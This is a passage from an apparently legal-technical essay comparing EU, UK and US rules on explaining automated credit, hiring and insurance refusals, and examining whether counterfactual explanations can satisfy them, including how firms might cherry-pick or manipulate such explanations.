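The CJEU adopted much of the opinion but did not repeat the verification test. It wrote that people can use their ordinary right of access to check whether the firm holds correct data about them, which is different from checking the firm's account of its reasoning. CK was entitled to a true explanation, but the court did not say that the firm must give her enough information to prove it true or false.

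A firm that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. A member state can't settle the outcome in advance, so EU law rules out Austria's general exclusion for trade secrets. A lender that considers its language model's instructions confidential would have to show them to the authority or court if they were part of the explanation.

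The Vienna court also asked whether the authority could use this material to check that the firm's explanation was accurate. The CJEU's answer covers only the weighing of interests. But the GDPR separately allows supervisory authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work, which should allow them to check accuracy too.

Counterfactuals have an advantage here, because an authority could require the lender to rerun the application with the changed income. The authority would not need the formula or anyone else's file, but it would need to be sure that the lender used the same model and settings.

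The firm may also have to show that its explanation is accurate. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate that it processes data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The CJEU has not said how this applies to explanations, but a lender that forwards a language model's unchecked answer would struggle to show that the answer is accurate. In the United States, the nearest equivalent was the footnote on validation that the CFPB withdrew.

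### When a human makes the decision

If an underwriter really makes the decision and only considers a model's advice, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably don't apply. Two newer EU laws cover some of these cases.

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, covers consumer loans. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so there has been almost no time for disputes about it.

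The explanation must cover the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. A counterfactual alone is probably not enough, because it describes only one way the result could have been different. The directive also treats the explanation as a form of "human intervention". A lender could presumably use a language model to draft it, but a chatbot's answer would probably not qualify if no employee looked at the file.

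Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is wider in some ways. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer (the firm using the system) bases on output from certain high-risk systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, filter job applications, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

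The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR should therefore apply first to a fully automated refusal, and Article 86 matters mostly when a human has used the system's output. Then a counterfactual about the model omits half of what Article 86 requires, because it doesn't tell the applicant what the underwriter did with the recommendation.

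BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer lobby, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide the reading of Article 86, since both concern a right to an explanation and use the word "meaningful". In BEUC's view, an explanation must also allow a consumer to recognise possible breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight, because otherwise she can't use her right to complain about them. No counterfactual could meet that requirement. But Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so BEUC asks for more than the text clearly provides. It wants official guidelines to fill the gap, and legislation if those don't work.

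#### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government guide for consumers, gave the start date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later postponed most of the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the omnibus did not amend it, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 therefore applies to no system before then.

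A transitional rule strengthens the deployer's argument. If a high-risk system was in use before Chapter III applies, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every lending or hiring system now in use, and some could remain exempt for years. An applicant refused today would therefore be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, but this is unclear from the Act.

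A Bulgarian court has asked the CJEU about the article in *Yettel Bulgaria* (2025), a dispute over unpaid phone bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the court submitted 17 questions in November 2024. The first is whether a consumer may learn which elements and parameters produced his automated invoices. Billing is not an obvious high-risk use, so the ruling may do little to clarify what the article requires for refusals.

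In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, separately from the omnibus on AI, which did not amend the GDPR. The new wording would make clear that a firm may treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automated refusals easier to justify, but the duty to explain them is in Article 15.

### The United Kingdom

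The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Firms may now make significant decisions by purely automated means on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision and let her respond to it, get human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as purely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and an employee's routine click is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after Brexit. A British lender can therefore cite paragraph 62 in support of a counterfactual,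 but it can be less sure than an EU lender that a court will agree.

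## Reasons owed in hiring and insurance, and under new state laws

European law gives applicants much the same right to an explanation whether a bank, an employer or an insurer refuses them. In the United States, the duty to explain is much weaker outside credit. Federal law mostly requires employers and insurers to tell applicants where outside information about them came from, so that they can correct it. Any duty to give reasons usually comes from state law.

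### Rejected job candidates

No federal law gives rejected job applicants a general right to know why they were rejected. Discrimination law forbids an employer to reject applicants for reasons such as race, sex or age, but the employer does not have to tell them its actual reason. It usually has to give one only after an applicant sues and presents some evidence of discrimination. If that reason proves false, a court may treat that as further evidence against the employer, so employers have a motive to say little in rejection letters.

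The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a little more when an employer uses a consumer report. A consumer report is information that an outside agency supplies about someone's credit, character, reputation or way of life, for use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. In hiring, the usual example is a background check.

Before rejecting a candidate because of such a report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so that she can point out mistakes. After rejecting her, it must send an adverse action notice that names the agency and tells her she can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors. The notice must also say that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The employer could explain the decision, but the Act does not require it to.

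Suppose a language model reads a candidate's résumé and background check and recommends rejecting her, mainly because she has no forklift licence but partly because of an old conviction in the report. The employer sends her the report and both notices, which is enough to comply with the Act, but she will probably conclude that the conviction cost her the job. It would be far more useful to tell her "With a forklift licence, we would have interviewed you", but the Act doesn't require the employer to do so.

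### The Eightfold lawsuit

Hiring software often scores how well each candidate fits the job. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, lists *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as a test of whether the FCRA's duties apply to such scores. The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports, which would make the company that sells them a consumer reporting agency.

The Act's wording gives this theory some support. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or *evaluates* information about people to supply reports to others, and a report can concern someone's "personal characteristics". The definition is not limited to credit bureaus. But a vendor that only runs software over applications the employer already holds looks more like a supplier of tools than of reports, so the theory seems stronger where the vendor adds data from elsewhere. The CFPB took a broad view of the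 definition in an October 2024 circular on hiring scores, but withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with its circulars on credit models.

Mills described the question as still open on 1 October 2026. If the plaintiffs win, employers will have to show candidates their scores before rejecting them. A candidate who learned that she scored 2 out of 5 could then dispute the data behind the score, but she would have no right to know why she scored 2.

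### Insurance refusals and higher premiums

An insurer does not have to send the applicant a consumer report before acting on it, but it must send a similar notice after an adverse action. In insurance, adverse actions include refusing cover and charging more because of the report.

In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court used a counterfactual to decide when an insurer owes a new customer this notice. The insurer compares the premium it offered with the one it would have offered without considering her credit information. If it charges her $1,420 a year and would otherwise have charged $1,300, it must notify her. It doesn't have to if it would have charged $1,420 anyway, even if her credit report is bad.

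An insurer whose language model sets premiums therefore has to know what the model would have done with different information. It could ask the model, but running the model again with that information is better. Deleting the credit report from the input may not be a fair test, because the model might treat a missing report as a bad sign. One of the insurers in the case substituted a neutral credit score instead.

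The insurer need not tell the customer what she would have paid, and the FCRA doesn't require it to give its reasons. More than a dozen states, including California, go further, with versions of a model privacy law that state insurance regulators wrote through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under these laws, an insurer that makes an adverse underwriting decision must give the person specific reasons in writing or tell her that she can ask for them. If she asks, she is generally also entitled to the specific information behind those reasons and the names of the institutions that supplied it.

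In one respect this is more than credit law requires, since a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without supporting detail. A counterfactual might meet this requirement fairly well. "Without the water-damage claim of March 2023, we would have insured your house" gives both the reason and the supporting item. The explanation would be incomplete if the insurer had also relied on the age of the roof.

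Many states have a separate rule for insurers that use credit information to set personal premiums. The National Council of Insurance Legislators' model law requires the insurer to describe up to four factors that were the primary influences on its decision, and phrases such as "poor credit history" are too general. This requirement is similar to Regulation B's requirement to give the principal reasons, and a single counterfactual has the same weakness under both.

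#### What insurance regulators have added for AI

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which many states have since issued. It concerns governance more than explanations. Regulators expect an insurer to have a written programme for managing its AI systems, to test them and to oversee outside suppliers. The programme should include a process for telling affected consumers that AI is in use and giving them an appropriate level of information. How strict an insurer's controls should be depends partly on how explainable the outcome is to the consumer. The bulletin creates no new duty to give specific reasons, so whether an insurer must give them still depends on each state's underwriting laws.

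New York's Circular Letter No. 7, which the state's Department of Financial Services issued in July 2024, is much more demanding. It covers AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. An insurer should disclose whether it uses either and tell the person that she can ask which specific data led to the decision. Its reasons for an adverse decision should detail *all* the information it relied on, including the source. It may not excuse vague reasons by pointing to a vendor's proprietary algorithm.

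A single counterfactual would almost always fail this standard. The letter is guidance on existing New York law, so it is weaker than a statute, but an insurer would be unwise to ignore how its regulator reads the law.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado has gone furthest towards a duty that covers several sectors. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in employment, lending, insurance, housing, education, health care and essential government services.

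The law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. A language model that only advises a recruiter is therefore often covered. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR generally doesn't apply if a human really makes the decision.

Tools that only summarise or organise information for human review are exempt. An employer that uses a model to condense 300 résumés into a paragraph each would usually not have to give notice, even though leaving out an applicant's forklift licence could lose her the job, as a low score could.

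A deployer, the firm that uses the system, has 30 days after an adverse outcome to give the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it
- a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct her data and to ask for human review.

The right to correction covers wrong facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. If a résumé parser missed the candidate's licence, she can have that corrected, but she can't demand a different score just because she thinks 2 out of 5 is unfair.

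Human review is available "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority and training to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and may not simply defer to the system. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, so a deployer that can't identify those factors will have trouble providing a proper review, whatever it puts in the notice.

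The law partly addresses a problem under Regulation B, where a lender might ask a newer model to explain an older model's refusal. Deployers must keep compliance records for three years, and these may include the system's version number. But the version number helps with checking a counterfactual only if the deployer can still run that version, and vendors retire language models, sometimes within a year or two.

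#### Insurers and enforcement

Most insurance applicants will gain little from the new Act. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an earlier Colorado law that forbids unfair discrimination through outside data and algorithms. These insurers must still follow the Act when hiring. The Act also lets the state's insurance commissioner write new rules on consumer notices, so the exemption may matter less in future.

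Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A candidate who receives a useless notice cannot sue over it under this Act, as Terry Fischl did over his car loan under federal credit law. Where the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the firm gets 60 days to fix it, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This arrangement expires in 2030. (The Act separately divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers.)

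### Colorado's rules on reasons

The Act's list of disclosures does not include the reasons for the decision. The repealed 2024 law required a statement of the "principal reason or reasons", and the attorney general's office put a similar duty into its draft rules. The office filed that draft on 11 August 2026, circulated a revision on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, reported that the office adopted the final rules on 19 November.

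The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set out in detail what a notice had to contain. The department revised the draft before adoption, so the draft's wording shows how the department approached the duty but is not a reliable guide to what a deployer must write in January.

The draft required notices to describe the principal reasons specifically and accurately. As under Regulation B, "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. "Credit score and length of employment" would be acceptable, and so would "health condition information", although that seems surprisingly vague for someone trying to understand the decision.

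Unlike Regulation B, the draft gave no method for choosing the principal reasons from the factors a system used. A deployer could have compared the applicant with an average, as lenders do, or looked for each factor that would have changed the outcome if it alone had been different. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, the second approach would select her income and her debt ratio but not her missed payment.

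The draft required more than Regulation B does about inferences and scores. If a system rejected a candidate because it inferred her socioeconomic status from her work history and address, the notice had to identify both the inference and the data behind it. If a score was a principal reason, the notice had to include the score. The requirement to disclose inferences matters for language models because they readily draw them from ordinary text. A counterfactual such as "With an address in another part of town, we would have interviewed you" might be true and might expose something objectionable, but the candidate would not learn from it what the model had inferred from her address.

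#### Two sample notices

The department included example notices for several sectors. In one, an employer uses a system to recommend promotions, and two people review its output. The notice tells a software developer that she is not eligible for a senior role and lists the principal reasons as her evaluation scores for the past six years and her technical assessment score. It does not state how far her scores fell short.

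An example about grants for home buyers comes closest to a counterfactual. The notice states that the applicant's income is above the programme's limit of $75,000, which is an automatic denial factor. She can infer that an income below $75,000 would have avoided that denial, but not that she would have received the grant. The draft required deployers to disclose any such factor. If they had refused someone because her file was incomplete, they also had to say what extra information they needed.

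The draft's rule on these notices did not mention counterfactuals, but it allowed a deployer to add information that would help the person understand how the system was used. A deployer could therefore have included a counterfactual beside the principal reasons. A separate rule required all communications under the Act to be accurate and not misleading. A false counterfactual would therefore be a violation even though the deployer did not have to include one, which would close a gap that a lender might try to exploit under Regulation B.

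#### When nobody can explain the output

Under the August draft, a deployer did not comply if it could not explain how the system had influenced the decision or used the person's data, or could not accurately give the principal reasons. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* concluded that employers cannot use a vendor's tool for Colorado employment decisions if the vendor cannot produce the principal reasons for an individual output.

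Read strictly, this provision would be a serious obstacle to using language models. A model will always produce some explanation when asked, but the draft required an accurate one, and a fluent answer doesn't show that the deployer can provide that. The provision resembles the CFPB's withdrawn position that a lender may not use a model too complicated to explain, but Colorado proposed its version as a binding rule.

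The Act requires a developer to supply the information a deployer reasonably needs for its notices. The Colorado Department of Law proposed that this include, as appropriate, instructions for determining the primary factors behind an output. A company that builds a hiring product on someone else's language model would have had to obtain that developer's documentation and pass it on.

The language model's developer may not have to provide this help, because its duties apply only if it marketed, configured or licensed the system for such decisions. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to screen résumés, against the chatbot company's terms, could owe candidates an explanation without being entitled to any help from the company.

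#### A gap for employers that use background checks

The draft also made an exception for deployers that had to send an FCRA notice. They could use it in place of Colorado's if they added the information about the system and the person's rights, but they did not have to add the principal reasons. In the department's example, an employer uses a system to choose 10 of 87 candidates for interview, draws on a consumer report, and sends FCRA notices to the other 77. Because the FCRA does not require employers to give reasons, the employer could have rejected all 77 without giving any.

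The Act itself has a narrower exception, for creditors, whose federal notices already contain reasons. If the final rules keep the wider exception, a win for the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case could perversely excuse Colorado employers that use AI scores from stating the principal reasons. These employers would owe candidates FCRA notices, and sending those notices would qualify them for the exception.

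The same example shows why counterfactuals are harder to state in hiring than in lending. A lender can use a fixed pass mark, but the eleventh-best candidate was rejected because ten others ranked higher. Whether "With two more years of experience, we would have interviewed you" is true depends on the other 86 applicants. To check it, the employer would have to rerun the whole ranking with that one résumé changed.

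### Objections and a lawsuit

Business groups complain mainly about which systems the rules cover. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued in July that the Act's threshold was already much lower than California's. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said the October revision improved on earlier drafts but still covered too much. The revision presumed that an output had materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result.

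Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption covers a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. This is a fair counterfactual point, since the output made no difference if the recruiter would have rejected the candidate without it. But the employer is in a much better position than the candidate to show this, and the revision let it do so with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. The department kept a presumption, and Staney quotes the adopted rule as covering a score or recommendation that the deployer reviews "before or during the decision-making process".

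The Chamber also opposed naming every source of personal data and giving people their final scores on request, because applicants might use the scores to work out how a model operates. Companies could make the same argument against counterfactuals. Each valid counterfactual reveals a point on the approving side of the decision boundary, and a minimal one reveals roughly where the boundary is. One counterfactual per applicant reveals little, but applicants could pool theirs to learn more.

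Businesses wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published. The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer advocates wanted stronger rules, and the privacy group EPIC asked for them at the same hearing.

PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that the adopted rules extend to automated decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reported that the August version required a review to finish within 45 days and barred the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology. A reviewer who asked the language model to explain its decision might well have broken that rule.

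The reported court challenge targets the earlier law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the attorney general agreed on 27 April to a stay of enforcement, before the legislature passed the replacement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October. It is unclear whether that agreement affects the new Act. A future challenger could argue that the attorney general had no power to require principal reasons because the legislature had left them out. The state could answer that the Act calls for rules that give consumers "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions, and that such information is hard to give without reasons.

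### California's right to the logic

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in *A view from DC* that California's regulations on automated decisions also begin to apply to businesses on 1 January 2027. The regulations come under the state's consumer privacy law. If a business uses an automated system for a significant decision about someone, that person can ask for information about the system's logic. The answer must let them understand how the system processed their personal information to produce its output, and how the business used that output in the decision. The business may withhold trade secrets.

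The wording is close to the GDPR's "logic involved". A counterfactual could form part of a good answer, but by itself it would show that one fact mattered without showing how the system handled the others. The answer would also have to describe the output for this particular person, so a general account of how language models read résumés would not be enough.

The right is much narrower than Colorado's. It covers only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, so a business can avoid it by having someone who understands the output consider it alongside other information, with real authority to change the result. The list of significant decisions includes lending but not insurance, and the privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws. The right will probably mainly benefit job candidates whom software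 rejects without human involvement, and they must ask for the information.

| Sector and law | Who owes reasons | Required content | Could a counterfactual fit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring: FCRA | Nobody | The consumer report, its source and the right to dispute it | Only as a voluntary extra |
| Insurance: FCRA | Nobody | The report's source and the right to dispute it | As a test of whether the insurer owes a notice for a higher premium |
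| Insurance: state underwriting laws | Insurers, in states that have adopted them | Specific reasons and, on request, the supporting information | Yes, if it covers every reason |
| Insurance: state laws on credit information | Insurers, in states that have adopted them | Up to four primary factors | Only if it covers all of them |
| Insurance: NAIC model bulletin | Nobody, beyond existing law | Notice that AI is in use and appropriate information | Yes, but the bulletin doesn't call for one |
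| Insurance: New York's Circular Letter No. 7 | Insurers in New York | All the information behind the decision, with sources | As an addition to the full reasons |
| Hiring and lending: Colorado's August draft | Deployers, except those that send a federal notice with Colorado's additions | Specific and accurate principal reasons, including inferences and scores | As an accurate addition to the principal reasons |
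| Insurance: Colorado's Act | Few insurers, since most count as compliant | The system's role, data sources and the person's rights | Rarely relevant |
| Mainly hiring: California's regulations | Businesses whose systems replace human decisions, on request | The logic that produced this person's output and how the business used it | As part of the answer |

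## Whether a counterfactual states the reasons for a refusal

Suppose the lender has run its model on the changed application and confirmed that "With an income of $55,000, we would have approved you" is true. Several of the laws described so far would let the lender send the applicant that sentence along with its reasons for the refusal. It is much less clear whether the sentence can replace the reasons, because income may not be the factor that counted most against her.

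### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues took their idea of an explanation from the philosophy of knowledge. On one well-known view, you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. In their adaptation, a fact explains a belief if the believer would not have held it had the fact been different. If the model would not have rated the applicant a bad risk at an income of $55,000, then her income of $42,000 explains the rating. The belief need not be sensible, so if someone trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains the trust.

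They also argued that counterfactuals are practical because the firm doesn't have to describe the model's internals. Even the small neural network in their paper, which predicts law students' grades from three inputs, has 941 weights. A counterfactual also helps to protect trade secrets, they said, since the firm discloses neither its formula nor other people's data.

Wachter and colleagues claimed that counterfactuals would exceed the GDPR's requirements, but they read the GDPR as requiring only general information about a system, not explanations of individual decisions. The CJEU has since rejected that reading, so firms now have to explain more than Wachter and colleagues assumed. However, the court also suggested that it could be enough to describe how different data would have affected the decision.

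### How a search finds a counterfactual

The search starts from the applicant's file and looks for a similar file that the model would approve. Wachter and colleagues write this as a quantity to make as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's real data, and x′ is a changed version that the search is trying out.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the changed version. The model itself stays fixed.
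- y′ is the desired output, here 60 points. The squared difference is zero if the changed version scores exactly 60, and it grows quickly as the score moves away from that.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real file and the changed one. Without this term, the search could just as well return an income of $55,000 together with dozens of pointless changes that cancel out.
- λ (lambda) sets the price of missing the target relative to the price of changing the file. If λ is small, the cheapest solution is to change almost nothing and stay refused, so the search repeats the calculation with larger and larger values until the output is close enough to the target.

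They suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. For example, incomes of $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $120,000 have a median of $50,000. Their distances from it are $20,000, $10,000, $0, $20,000 and $70,000, and the median of those distances, $20,000, is the median absolute deviation. An extra $13,000 of income therefore counts as 13/20 = 0.65. This measure tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two features, which are easier to read.

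Suppose the deviation is $20,000 for income and 8 percentage points for the debt ratio. Changing income then gains more points per deviation than changing the debt ratio, so the search changes only income. At λ = 0.01 it stops at $52,500, which scores 57.5 points. It reaches $54,750 at λ = 0.1 and $54,975 at λ = 1.

The formula alone always stops just short of getting her approved, because doing so slightly reduces the distance. The lender must therefore round up to $55,000 and run the model on that figure. If the model approves, the lender can use the counterfactual; otherwise the search continues. This last run makes a searched counterfactual valid by construction, because it removes any candidate that fails.

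Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with a standard training algorithm, which needs access to the model's internals. Other searches need only the model's outputs. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) describes one for credit scorecards that swaps in values from the training data, favours the most promising candidates and recombines them. A lender that rents a language model from another company would probably need the second kind.

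### The missed payment and the $55,000

Suppose the lender's updated averages for applicants who just pass are an income of $45,000, a debt ratio of 40% and 0.4 missed payments. That gives them 45 + 60 − 40 − 4 = 61 points, 14 more than our applicant. The table shows where she lost those 14 points, and what would have happened if she had improved one factor as far as necessary or possible.

| Factor | Her file | Average of those who just passed | Points lost against them | Improving only this factor |
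| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | 6 | Refusal, with 57 points and a clean record |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 40% | 5 | Approval at 32% |
| Income | $42,000 | $45,000 | 3 | Approval at $55,000 |

Under the first of the two methods that the CFPB's interpretations accept, the missed payment is the applicant's first principal reason and income her last. Yet a higher income would have got her the loan, while removing the missed payment would not have. With the old averages, income came second and the debt ratio last, although her file and the rule were the same.

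Both results are correct, because a principal reason measures how far she falls behind a comparison group, and a counterfactual how far she is from the decision boundary. She can't have fewer than zero missed payments, so that factor can contribute at most ten of the 13 points she needs. Her income has no such limit. But $55,000 is $10,000 more than a typical applicant who just passes earns, so her high income would be making up for her debts and her missed payment. If the lender sent her only the $55,000 statement, she might well conclude that low income was her main problem, when it was the smallest of the three.

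*Feature attribution*, which gives each factor a number for its share in the result, produces similar results. Shapley values, the best-known kind, are calculated by switching the factors one at a time from a reference person's values to the applicant's, and averaging each factor's effect over every possible order. For a rule that only adds up points, Shapley values measured against the average just-passing applicant are exactly the 6, 5 and 3 in the table.

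*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) treats this as an argument for counterfactuals. It shows that a factor can have a large importance weight without affecting the decision, and concludes that these weights are often a poor way to explain decisions. The missed payment is such a factor, at least when nothing else changes.

The argument is strong if an explanation should identify what would have changed the result, but weaker if the applicant is entitled to know what the lender counted against her. The missed payment lowered her score by ten points, and if the credit bureau recorded it by mistake, she has good reason to want to know about it.

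Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace the difference between principal reasons and counterfactuals to two ideas of what respect for the applicant requires. Principal reasons justify the decision to her, because she deserves to know which factors dominated it, while counterfactuals offer practical guidance on how her choices would affect the outcome. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also point out that neither of the CFPB's two methods uses the decision boundary.

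This is a problem for a lender that wants to pick its principal reasons by searching for counterfactuals. It may use this method only if the results are substantially similar to those of an accepted method, and here the search would leave out the factor that the first method ranks highest. The two approaches will agree for many applicants, but the lender can't assume that they always will.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

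Our applicant has at least three true counterfactuals, and people assessed by more complicated models have many more, so somebody has to choose which to send. Bordt, Finck and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022).

Which counterfactual is closest depends on how the lender scales each feature, as it did with Gower's distance, so a distance measure is not a neutral way to choose one. Most applicants have no missed payments, so the median absolute deviation for that feature is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The lender therefore has to pick a scale by hand. Suppose it picks 0.5, so that removing one missed payment counts as 2. The table compares the resulting distances with those from the simplest alternative, which adds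 up the squares of the raw changes (in thousands of dollars, percentage points and missed payments).

| Change that leads to approval | Distance using deviations | Distance using raw squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of $55,000 | 0.65 | 169 |
| Debt ratio of 32% | 1.63 | 169 |
| No missed payment and an income of $45,000 | 2.15 | 10 |

The income change is the smallest of the three on one measure and ties for the largest on the other. Wachter and colleagues' results for law students also depended on the measure. When the search used raw squared differences, its counterfactual for one student with a grade average of 2.7 was that an average of 8.4 would have given him a typical predicted score. When it used the deviation measure, it changed the students' entrance exam scores and kept their grade averages the same.

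The 8.4 is absurd, so a lender would notice it and fix the scale. Barocas and colleagues are more concerned about choices that look reasonable. An extra $5,000 of income might be equivalent to a year in the same job in one lender's data, while the figure might be $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure reflects how hard it is for a particular applicant to earn more or to stay in her job. To find out, the lender would have to invade her privacy by asking about her health, family and plans.

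A lender can reasonably prefer factors that people can easily change, but its counterfactuals will then tend to leave out race, age and anything else that they can't change. Barocas and colleagues warn that an applicant might therefore believe that she could have changed the outcome, when the decision depended mostly on something outside her control.

Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a model that was biased against black students. For both black students in their table, the counterfactual included being white. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score, although the same model had assessed all five. They concluded that a counterfactual that mentions race is evidence that race affected the decision, but leaving race out is not evidence that it had no effect.

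#### When the lender prefers some explanations

A lender may want to use this choice to avoid a lawsuit or sell a more profitable loan. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without saying how to qualify for a cheaper one. The applicant might not realise that a cheaper loan was possible.

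Bordt and colleagues call such situations adversarial, since the firm that writes the explanation and the person who receives it want different things. They argue that after-the-fact explanations are unsuitable in these situations, because the firm can pick a convenient one without saying anything false. The firm can also influence the explanations by choosing the model. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical person from one credit model, fewer than half also worked on a second model that had made the same decision.

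Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a firm could go further and train a model to mislead the search for counterfactuals. To an auditor using a standard search on their models, men and women would seem to need similarly difficult changes to get approved. After a slight alteration to the men's data, such as half a year of age, the same search found much easier changes for them. These changes were about half as large on the credit data. On a crime dataset, where the groups were communities, one search found changes one-twentieth the size. The models were about as accurate as normal ones.

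The distant counterfactuals in this experiment were still valid, so running the model on them would not have exposed the manipulation. They were not minimal, because the search had missed much smaller changes that would also have worked. Randomly varying the starting point, using fewer features and using a simpler model each made the manipulation harder, but sometimes reduced accuracy. The experiment used neural networks on numerical data, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a language model. A lender with bad intentions would hardly need the method, since it could choose from 100 counterfactuals produced without manipulation.

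A ranking of reasons also depends on the method chosen. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one person and one model, and got markedly different rankings. The CFPB's two accepted methods can also produce different rankings, as our applicant's case showed. But the CFPB has named two methods and requires others to give similar results, while no comparable rule limits which counterfactual a lender may pick.

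### When factors interact

The points rule scores each factor separately and adds the scores. More complicated models often don't, which makes it harder even to say what an accurate list of reasons would contain.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied a procedure for writing adverse action notices. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed it, and the bank later sought a patent for it. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

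In their example, an applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning she has borrowed much of her available credit. Together these add 4 to her risk score, but either alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if she corrects only this | Added risk if this were her only problem |
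| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either her history or her utilisation would reduce her risk score more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. And if she had to lower her score by 3.5 to be approved, every counterfactual that changed a single factor would change one that the notice left out.

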